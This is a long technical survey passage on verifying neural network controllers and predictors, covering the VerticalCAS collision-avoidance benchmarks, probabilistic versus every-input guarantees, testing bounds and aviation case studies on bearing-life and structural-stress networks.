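VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes it as open-source logic loosely modelled on ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Results about VerticalCAS therefore do not carry over directly to ACAS X systems. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

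The benchmark has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once a second, the network for the previous advisory takes as input the intruder's relative height, the aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two are no longer horizontally separated. It then outputs one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb".

The path also depends on how the pilot responds. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models the same encounter with a pilot who can choose among three accelerations. After an advisory to climb, these are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². If the aircraft already complies with the advisory, the pilot holds the climb rate. The pilot chooses once a second, so there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds.

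At the start, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards it, with 25 seconds left before they meet. The property requires the height difference to exceed 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools in the 2026 competition did not cover every sequence of choices, because they assumed either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

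| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach give the same results in all eight cases. JuliaReach's four results, all for the middle acceleration, match theirs. No run took more than half a second. By contrast, the 2020 tool by Akintunde and colleagues covered all three accelerations at every step, and it took 9 to 13 minutes to check the height after six seconds, even with eight parallel processes.

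At 22.5 ft/s, whether the property holds depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. Akintunde and colleagues give a path in which the network advises a climb every second and the pilot accelerates at only g/4. After three seconds, the aircraft is 97.7 feet above the intruder, which violates the property. With the same advisories and the middle acceleration, it would stay about 103 feet away.

This check cannot show whether the aircraft will nearly collide, because it covers only the period from 24 to 15 seconds before they meet and considers only height. A violation means that the aircraft are at similar heights while still far apart horizontally, and Akintunde and colleagues report that they later left the unsafe band. A proof covers nothing after the 15-second mark, so it does not show that the aircraft will be at different heights when they meet.

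### How far the tools reach

Other benchmarks show where closed-loop verification becomes difficult.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor: reach and hold a height | 192 | 5 s, 50 decisions | proved by CORA (33 seconds) and CROWN-Reach (58 minutes); JuliaReach undecided |
| Cart-pole: balance a pole | not stated | 10 s, 500 decisions | proved by CORA for a smaller starting set |
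| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 512 | 40 s, 40 decisions | undecided by both tools that report a result |

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The solved problems were nearly the same as in 2025. The docking system has only four state variables, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of distance, and the sets that CORA computed grew uncontrollably.

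Shrinking the starting set often makes a proof possible. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor after each of six starting ranges was cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA verified the cart-pole with each range cut to 40% of its width. These proofs are valid but leave out most of the starting states the benchmark was meant to cover.

Training can also make verification faster. In one benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network, trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

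### Proofs without a time limit

A cruise control must be safe however long the trip is, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out. Their method starts with a control envelope, which lists the actions that are safe in each state. Researchers first prove, without reference to any network, that a system obeying the envelope stays inside an invariant I. A verifier then checks that

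for all x in I, π(x) is one of the actions that the envelope allows in x.

Most envelopes, like the car's stopping-distance test, contain squares or products, which standard verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues enclose the resulting curves between straight lines, pass the pieces to a standard verifier, and check any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This took between 47 and 300 seconds for their own cruise-control example.

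They also studied vertical collision-avoidance networks with 270 neurons each, using an envelope that other researchers had proved safe. Their analysis covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. It considered only intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

For an intruder in level flight, the tool proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" never give an advisory outside the envelope. The networks for the other six previous advisories all had counterexamples, spread over 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. This counterexample accounts for horizontal distance, unlike the violations in the competition. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the networks used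 after "do not climb" and "do not descend" had counterexamples.

This method needs somebody to supply an envelope and an invariant. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) instead continues reachability analysis until it produces no new states. If it reaches that point, the sets computed so far together form an invariant, and the proof holds for any length of time. Bacci applied this to cruise control, a bouncing ball and a cart-pole. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) covers planning tasks whose states are whole numbers. It groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, then checks whether the policy can reach a group that contains an unsafe state. This proof also holds for any number of steps, but people have to choose the conditions.

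Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether all paths eventually reach a target. The problem is undecidable even with one starting state and no uncertainty about what happens next. In their proof, the network and its environment simulate a computer program. Two real numbers store the program's memory, and each step of the path carries out one step of the program. The path reaches its target exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

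Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable. Akintunde and colleagues consider a language that can combine statements about all paths with statements about some path, up to a fixed depth. Verifying properties in this language is PSpace-hard and in coNExpTime, so it may take exponential time or worse. Checking the simpler property that no path enters an unsafe set within k steps is coNP-complete. In theory, that is no harder than proving a property of a single decision by a ReLU network, although the formulas grow with each step.

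The undecidability theorem does not rule out proofs for particular policies. Teuber and colleagues show that if engineers already have an invariant and an envelope written as polynomial conditions, checking a ReLU network against them is decidable. However, the search for an invariant may fail.

### What a closed-loop proof assumes

Every closed-loop proof relies on a description of the system, and the network is often the only part of the system that engineers know exactly. The cruise-control equations account for air drag but not hills or wet roads, and the lead car follows a single braking command. A real driver might brake harder, release the brake and brake again.

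Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the aircraft follows advisories exactly and immediately, and that the sensors are perfect. All three assumptions make the policy's task easier. A policy that fails under them is therefore clearly faulty, but a proof of safety under them is weaker evidence that the policy is safe in practice. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof does not cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who hesitates.

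Engineers can replace an exact assumption with a range, for example by letting the lead car brake at anything from 0 to 8 m/s² or each sensor reading be wrong by up to a stated amount. The proof then covers every value in the range, but the reachable sets grow faster and some policies will no longer pass. Julian and Kochenderfer proved collision-avoidance networks safe for aircraft with bounded dynamics, and found that looser bounds can lead to unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that could allow for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. That method analysed a simpler system, in which each aircraft had one fixed speed, and still took 227 hours of processor time.

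Another restriction is that the sets of starting states are small. The cruise-control proof covers a box of starting states in which each car's speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. To cover 0 to 40 m/s for both cars, engineers would need 200 × 200 = 40,000 boxes. At three seconds each, that is about 33 hours of computing, which would be feasible for a manufacturer. But each additional quantity that varies, such as each car's initial acceleration, multiplies the number of boxes. Many of the boxes would also contain states from which no policy could keep the required gap, so engineers would have to identify and exclude those states.

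A model can also contain mistakes. The competition report gives VerticalCAS climb rates as 1,500 or 2,500 feet per second, as do Akintunde and colleagues, but these speeds are faster than sound. Teuber and colleagues give the rates in feet per minute, so 1,500 is 25 feet per second. If a tool's pilot model treats the rates as feet per second, the modeled pilot will keep accelerating long after reaching the advised rate. A verifier would not detect this error, because it takes the model as given.

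### Extending the scheme to general AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions may change after deployment. The main objection, set out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, nobody can yet model how a new virus would affect a human body, or measure the body precisely enough to start such a simulation. A reader of that essay replied in a comment that useful specifications can be much narrower, such as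 a guarantee that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to overestimate the range of possible outcomes, so it need not be exact. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn such models from experience, with a measurable error. These replies make the proposal plausible for narrow devices with well-understood physics. The objection still seems strong for systems that interact freely with people, because the error in new conditions may exceed the error measured in past ones.

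## Should a property hold for every input or with high probability?

A verifier rejects a property if it finds a single counterexample, however rarely that input occurs. Safety engineers usually ask how often a failure will happen. For transport aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the average probability of a failure per flight hour. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins; 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which may kill or seriously injure a few people; and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which usually destroys the aircraft.

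The circular distinguishes failures from errors, which are mistakes in design that developers must find and correct through a disciplined process. A flaw in a trained network is closer to an error, but it will still make the network go wrong at some rate. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's wrong outputs appear at random because its surroundings supply varied inputs, even though the program stays the same. If each input has a probability p of causing a wrong output, the probability of at least one wrong output in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about np when np is small. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second will read 360,000 on a ten-hour flight, so p must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the probability of a wrong output below 10⁻⁹ for the whole flight.

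### The case for probabilistic properties

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that correctness for neural networks should be defined probabilistically. The inputs a network receives come from some distribution, so it is natural to judge the network by that distribution. If a network lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. They add that training involves chance, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly over its entire input space.

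Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, write a probabilistic property as

P(f(X) ∈ Y) ≥ η,

where X is a random input from a known distribution, Y is the set of acceptable outputs, and η is the required probability, such as 0.999.

Unlikely inputs are a stronger reason than random training to require a property only with high probability. Bak and Tran's random simulations of aircraft at changing relative heights produced a near collision only about once in 20 million runs. An operator might accept that rate, but a verifier checking every input would report a violation. Chance also affects which network training produces, but the finished network always gives the same output for the same input, and Katz and colleagues proved most of their ACAS Xu properties for every input in the chosen regions.

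### The case for covering every input

A backward search like Bak and Tran's can find these rare encounters, and a hostile pilot could then fly one on purpose, so a failure rate is meaningful only if nobody is looking for the failure. The FAA's circular excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events it considers, so meeting its limits would not show that a system can withstand an attack.

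A proof for every input holds for any input distribution, even one that changes after release. Mangal and colleagues accept that the distribution is typically unknown and suggest approximating it from the available data. This works worst for rare, severe events. If a dangerous kind of encounter happens on one flight in a million, records of 100,000 flights will probably contain no example of it. A distribution fitted to those records could overestimate or underestimate the encounter's probability by a factor of a hundred, and any failure rate calculated from it could be wrong by a similar factor.

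The drawback is that the property must be true everywhere in the region. If it is not, engineers can shrink the region or settle for one of several weaker guarantees.

| Method | Guarantee | Confidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for every input | The property holds throughout a region | Certain | The region contains the inputs that matter |
| Testing without failures | The failure rate is below about 3/N | 95% | Tests are independent and match real use |
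| Bounds on probability | The probability of meeting the property lies between two numbers | Certain | The input distribution is known |
| Sampling a region's volume | Nearly all of the region gives the required output | Chosen, such as 99.9% | Samples are uniform over the region |
| Conformal prediction | A new output falls within a set with a chosen probability | Built into that probability, as an average | New inputs come from the same source as the samples |
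| Formal bound on generalisation error | The error stays below a limit throughout a region | Certain | The correct outputs are known well enough across the region |

### How much testing a small failure rate needs

A network with failure rate p passes all of N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). This probability falls to 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. If a network passes every test, 3/N is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of at least 95%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in medicine, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced.

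To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷, engineers need about 30 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 47 million in total. For 99.9% confidence, they need 69 million tests without a failure.

Running a small network this many times is easy. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) timed a collision-avoidance system at about 20 microseconds per decision, so 30 million decisions would take about ten minutes. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With a formal property, a program can check each output, which removes much of that work.

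Finding independent inputs that match real use is harder. Successive decisions in one encounter are nearly identical, so 30 million decisions from a million encounters provide much less evidence than 30 million separate encounters. The problem is extreme at aviation's strictest limits, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of a system with that failure probability, running in real time, would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Their per-input limit of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ would require about 10¹⁵ tests. At 20 microseconds each, 1,000 computers could run them in eight months, but nobody has 10¹⁵ independent inputs from real flights.

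### Calculating the probability of a violation

If engineers know the input distribution, they can bound the probability of a violation without random tests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method cuts the input space into boxes, placing the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and a verifier sorts the boxes into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method then splits the most probable undecided box and repeats.

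They applied this to property 2 on nine ACAS Xu networks, taking between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes for each. For one network, the property holds with a probability between 0.923 and 0.972, so at least 2.8% of inputs from the assumed distribution violate it. For another, the range is 0.985 to 1, so the probability of a violation could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5%. These figures are more informative than a verdict of "violated", but it is unclear which rule they describe, because Li and colleagues say that the property forbids "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, while the original property only forbids it from having the worst score.

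The bounds are also far too wide for a limit of 10⁻⁷. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, between 8% and 65% of the probability remained undecided. Longer runs would narrow the bounds, but they wouldn't cover every input. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, Li and colleagues analyze only a large box of inputs, which in their example holds more than 99.999% of the probability. The part left out could be as much as 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit, so engineers would need a larger box.

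Wang and Tsiotras split on neurons instead of inputs, which works better when there are many inputs. They prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. But if the distribution is not Gaussian, the method may have to estimate probabilities by sampling, and the answer then carries a confidence level.

### Measuring the share of a region

When the input distribution is unknown, researchers often measure the volume of the part of the input region where the property fails. A more detailed task is to find the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. Finding it exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem, so practical tools approximate it.

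Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, present a sampling method called RF-ProVe. It runs the network on 20,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the region and trains decision trees to divide the region into boxes. It keeps the boxes in which every sampled input gives the required output, then tests them with fresh samples. The number of samples per box is

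n = ln δ / ln R,

where R is the share of the box that must give the required output and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. If all 1,379 samples pass, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of the box gives the required output. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three.

The table compares RF-ProVe with an exact method and with PREMAP, which returns only boxes it has proved correct. VerticalCAS is the collision-avoidance system from the closed-loop competition, and Dubins rejoin is an aerospace control task.

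| Task and method | Boxes | Share of preimage covered | Wrong inputs in boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VerticalCAS, PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VerticalCAS, RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin, PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe saves a lot of time on the harder task, but its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. With 100 candidate boxes, the chance that at least one bad box passes could reach 10%. Engineers can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of boxes, which raises n to only 2,297.

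A more serious limitation is that the share of the input range where a network violates a property can differ from the probability of a violation in use. Suppose a collision-avoidance network violates a property throughout a box that spans a tenth of the range of each of three inputs, such as the intruder's direction, heading and speed. The box fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the input range. If every input were equally likely, the network would violate the property in one encounter in 1,000. But aircraft follow common routes at similar speeds, so 5% of real encounters might fall in that box, and the network would then violate the property in 50 encounters in 1,000. Volume can also overstate the risk, since a violating region that fills 5% of the range may contain only encounters that never occur.

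The boxes are still useful because, unlike a single percentage of volume, they show an engineer where the violations lie, and the engineer can then ask how often aircraft meet in that way.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses samples from the distribution instead of a model of it. In the basic procedure, as *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes it, one draws independent samples of a number, sorts them and reads off a limit. For example, an engineer runs a network on 999 inputs and records how far each output lies from a predicted value. The limit is the 990th smallest of these distances. The distance for a new input from the same source will be within the limit with a probability of at least 990/1,000, or 99%. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the same procedure needs almost ten million samples.

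The method works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), on networks that label each part of an image, describes how to turn the samples into a box that contains the output for an unseen input with high probability. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, includes a conformal method because it scales better to large networks and inputs. The competition's verdicts, "holds" and "violated", do not show whether a result is a probabilistic guarantee or a proof.

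According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), the guarantee from conformal prediction assumes that the samples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The resulting set may also be far from the full set of outputs that the network can produce, so conformal prediction is a poor substitute for a proof of local robustness. Adversarial images can be extremely rare among random disturbances, so a set that covers 99.9% of those disturbances doesn't show that an attacker will fail. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If fewer than 1% of encounters are head-on, a network could exceed the limit in every one of them and still stay within it 99% of the time.

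Conformal prediction fits better where the hazard is random error. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines it with reachability analysis for systems in which a network estimates a quantity such as a car's position in its lane. Conformal prediction limits the error of the estimate, and reachability analysis then computes every path the system could take if the errors stay within that limit, so the engineer does not have to verify the image network itself. However, the risks add up along a path. If each limit holds with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that at least one of 50 estimates exceeds its limit could be as high as 5%, unless each calibration sample is a whole path.

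### Proving a bound on generalisation error

A network generalises well if it remains accurate on inputs outside its training data. Engineers usually estimate this statistically, but *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method for proving it. The method divides the input space into regions, and in each one a verifier tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, engineers sample or generate new data and divide the region further. Collins Aerospace developed the method and used it to verify a network that performs an avionics function.

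Bounding the error between data points requires knowing how much the correct answer can change between them. Suppose the correct answer is 10 at x = 0 and changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. It then lies between 9.8 and 10.2 for x between −0.1 and 0.1. If a verifier proves that the network's output lies between 9.9 and 10.3 over that interval, the error is at most 0.5. To prove a limit of 0.4, engineers could split the interval and compute the correct answer at the middle of each half.

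A successful proof needs no input distribution and has no confidence level. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Clavière limits the method to functions with a few bounded inputs. The method also requires a way to compute the correct answer for any input, which is possible for a network that replaces a slow calculation but not for one that recognises pedestrians.

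If a complete table of correct answers exists, engineers can check the network against all of it. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this for simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks at every point in the original tables and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct advisory in a smaller table called a safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The networks matched 99.65% of the horizontal table and 97.77% of the vertical one. With their safety nets, they take up about 5 MiB and 223 MiB respectively, whereas the full tables for the real system need at least 4 GiB.

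Christensen and colleagues describe the resulting generalisation gap as zero, which is true at the points in the table. The system rounds any input between those points to the nearest one and always gives that point's advisory. Whether the advisory suits the aircraft's exact position depends on how fine the grid is. The original systems interpolate between points instead, and an earlier version of the safety net used proofs that cover whole boxes of inputs.

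### Combining proofs and tests

Mangal and colleagues expected that checking probabilistic properties would take both sampling and analysis of the network's structure. Combining the two can reduce the testing needed. For example, suppose a verifier proves a property on a region that receives 99.9% of real inputs. Any violation must then come from the other 0.1%. To show that the overall violation rate is below 10⁻⁷, testers need to show that the rate among those remaining inputs is below 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 30 million. If the unproved region receives 5% of real inputs, the number of tests rises to 1.5 million.

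*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for statistical bounds on generalisation error. The benefit of a proof depends on how likely inputs are to fall in the verified region, so a small region that covers common cases can be more useful than a large one that covers unusual cases. The work is theoretical and leaves practical use to later research.

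Engineers still have to measure how many real inputs fall outside the proved region and test the system on inputs from outside it. Only one in 1,000 recordings of real use falls outside the region, so they would need to collect about 30 million recordings to get 30,000 tests. A simulator can produce these inputs directly, but the result then depends on how closely the distribution of simulated inputs matches the real one.

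## How are properties chosen for a given application?

In a safety-critical project, engineers should be able to trace each property back to a harm that the system could cause. They start from a hazard and derive a requirement on the whole system, the conditions in which it applies, a requirement on the model, and finally a formula with numbers.

In one of these cases, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the aviation regulator, worked with Collins Aerospace to apply formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. The network's input is a series of measurements taken over time, and maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on the project in April 2023, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises it.

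### From a hazard to a formula

The table follows a bearing through the steps, with made-up numbers.

| Step | Example | Who decides | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The estimate is too high and the bearing fails in service | Safety engineers and operators | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| System requirement | Mechanics replace the bearing at least 50 flight hours before it fails | Aircraft maker, operator and regulator | The effect of inspections and other safeguards |
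| Operating conditions (ODD) | Listed bearing types, shaft speeds, temperatures and flight phases | System engineers | Conditions missing from the list |
| Requirement on the model | Sensor noise barely changes the estimate, and signs of wear never raise it | Bearing and machine learning specialists | Accuracy, which neither rule covers |
| Property | If readings change by up to 5%, the estimate moves by at most 20 hours | Verification engineers | Cases outside the chosen ranges |
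| Check | Good models pass and bad ones fail | Reviewers outside the team | Faults that none of the trial models has |

Hazard analysts can draw on several kinds of evidence. ReMAP's *Deliverable D7.1 v1.0* (2020), from a European project on aircraft maintenance, uses a simulation of the maintenance process, a brainstorming session with experts from KLM, accident and incident reports on health monitoring, and standards documents. It helps to examine the whole process because some hazards lie outside the network. For example, a mechanic who sees a prediction of long remaining life may skip an inspection that would have found an unrelated crack.

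The system requirement determines how much harm a wrong estimate can do. Maintenance credit, for example, lets health monitoring count towards scheduled maintenance. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), an operator can get this credit only for tasks that do not affect safety. For these tasks, a wrong estimate mainly costs money. If regulators extended the credit to safety inspections, the property's formula could stay the same, but engineers would have to justify its numbers again.

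The ODD supplies the preconditions, and it should also guide the choice of training data. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a network whose training did not match its specification. The training simulator assumed maximum braking power, which contradicted the formal specification. It also very rarely made the car in front brake, so the network had little chance to learn the situation the safety rule covered. The verification produced 538 examples of unsafe behaviour.

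The driving rule was closely tied to the hazard. The researchers derived it from a formal model of two cars, so proving that it held would have guaranteed that the cars never crash, however long the trip. Bearing wear has no comparably simple equations. Operators want an estimate close to a bearing's true remaining life, but nobody knows that value while the bearing is still working. Engineers instead verify properties that any sensible estimator would have, and they measure accuracy separately on bearings that have already failed.

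### The bearing properties

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) formalises requirements such as stability and monotonicity for the Collins network. Versions of these properties also appear in the yearly verification competition.

Stability limits how far the estimate may move when some readings change. Let x be a recorded window of readings, J the set of readings that may change, and δ the largest change as a fraction of each reading. The property can then be written as

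for all x′, if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ δ|xⱼ| for j in J and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other j, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives values of δ from 5% to 40% and between 2 and 16 changed readings.

Monotonicity is easy to misread. Kirov and colleagues explain that the word describes the sequence of values that a condition indicator takes within the window, and not how the estimated life responds to one indicator. A condition indicator is a number that tracks wear. If its recorded values are c₁, …, c_T and higher values mean more wear, one formula that fits this description is

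for all s, 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ … ≤ s_T ≤ δ ⇒ f(c + s) ≤ f(c),

with all other readings fixed. In words, if the indicator climbs faster than it did in the recording, the estimated life must not get longer. The competition uses shifts of 5% to 20%.

The third type is an if-then rule, such as "if the indicators are all in the heavily worn range, the estimate is at most 100 hours". These rules exclude networks that give the same output for every input, which stability and monotonicity allow. The rule above excludes a network that always outputs "500 hours", and a similar rule for new bearings would exclude one that always outputs "50 hours".

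The wide spread of values for δ suits a competition, which needs both easy and hard problems. For a maintenance decision, engineers would want a single value based on the error of the actual sensors. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, thank two people for feedback on the properties and for supplying the bearing data, so the properties had some outside review. For fault detection in satellites, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verifier Marabou to measure how far the input can change before the network's output becomes unstable. This avoids choosing δ in advance, but somebody still has to compare the result with the noise in the satellite's sensors.

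### From global properties to local ones

The requirement is global, because the estimate should be stable around every window that the equipment could record. A verifier would have to compare two variable inputs, x and x′, over the whole ODD. Kirov and colleagues instead checked a representative set of local properties, one for each point in the test dataset. Each property fixes x, so f(x) is a number. If the estimate is 400 hours and ε is 20, the postcondition becomes 380 ≤ f(x′) ≤ 420, which existing tools accept.

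Each local proof is exact, but generalizing from the test points to all other windows is only statistical. If the verifier proves the property at all of 300 independently chosen test points, then by the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that the property fails at no more than about 1% of windows from the same source. Kirov and colleagues leave evidence for the reduction, and bounds on its error, to future work.

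The properties also leave a gap because each one holds some readings fixed. A window of 100 readings would have 4,950 ways to choose two that may change and more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose 16, so the properties can cover only a sample of these choices. A faulty sensor would probably disturb all of its own readings in the window at once, so engineers should choose J, the set of readings that may change, by sensor and not at random.

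The verification combined abstract interpretation (the family of methods that includes bound propagation) with simulations to find counterexamples. If neither step proves or refutes a property, it remains undecided. Kirov and colleagues conclude that the approach is applicable. EASA calls the demonstration concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but says the tools need further development to handle larger models.

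Engineers can avoid part of this work by building the properties into the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* describes a jet engine estimator whose structure is meant to keep its estimates bounded and monotonic under stated conditions. Nobody has run a solver to confirm this. The design also cannot help with a kind of failure that the model does not register.

### Two meanings of robustness

The competition calls the first bearing property "robustness", whereas Kirov and colleagues call it "stability". Cofer explains the aviation terms:

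- **Stability** concerns small changes around training data, which machine learning researchers usually call local robustness.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD. It resembles the tests with abnormal inputs in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.
- **Generalisation** concerns inputs inside the ODD but between the training points.

In control theory, stability has yet another meaning, that a system settles down after a disturbance.

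These differences affect which properties an engineer needs. Suppose the ODD for a bearing ends at 120 °C and most recordings are between 60 and 90 °C. Local properties at the test points can show stability in the aviation sense but will barely cover the range from 115 to 125 °C. A report that the network is "robust" could therefore mislead a certifier, even if it satisfies a machine learning reviewer. An if-then rule can cover the boundary without any recorded data, for example by requiring a cautious estimate whenever the temperature exceeds 115 °C.

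### Airbus's load and braking networks

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that replace a slow engineering simulation. Each network takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts the stress at 81 places in its structure. The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for use. Airbus had previously assessed stability by randomly sampling inputs around each test point.

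The property allows every load to change by up to 5% at once:

for all x′, if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 0.05|xⱼ| for every j, then |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ tᵢ for every i.

The tolerance tᵢ is 1 if the predicted stress fᵢ(x) is between −10 and 10, and 5% of the prediction otherwise. Experts on aircraft structures provided the safety requirements that these numbers are based on. The team checked 1,000 test points, first by searching for counterexamples, then with bound propagation, and finally with a slower complete verifier.

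| | Trained for 2 epochs | Trained for 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by bound propagation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the complete verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time, all three steps | 17 s | 320 s |
| Time, complete verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Training for more epochs (passes through the training data) made almost no difference to stability, so stability is not a sign that a network has learned its task well.

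The violations may be partly due to the property itself. In a structure that deforms elastically, each component of stress is a weighted sum of the loads. If all the terms have the same sign, raising every load by 5% raises the stress by exactly 5%, which is the most the property allows, so even a perfect network would have no room for error. If the terms have opposite signs, a perfect network can violate the property. Suppose one load contributes 100 and another −80, for a total stress of 20. Raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, so the true stress changes by 9 when the property allows a change of only 1.

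The looser tolerance at small stresses could also explain why Ducoffe and colleagues found almost no violations there. The tolerance is at least 10% of the prediction for predictions up to 10, then drops to 5%, so a prediction of 10 may move by 1 but a prediction of 10.1 may move by only about 0.5. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits. A simple check would be to run the original simulation on each counterexample, because the rule is wrong if the simulation also breaks the limit.

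Engineers should make this check before training a network to satisfy the rule. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes training on disturbed inputs while either keeping the original answer as the label or limiting the label to the permitted range. In the example above, this would teach the network to answer at most 21 when the true stress is 29, and underestimating stress is the dangerous error. The paper also reports that training separate networks with formal bounds for five problematic outputs cut the success rate of attacks by 5% to 10%.

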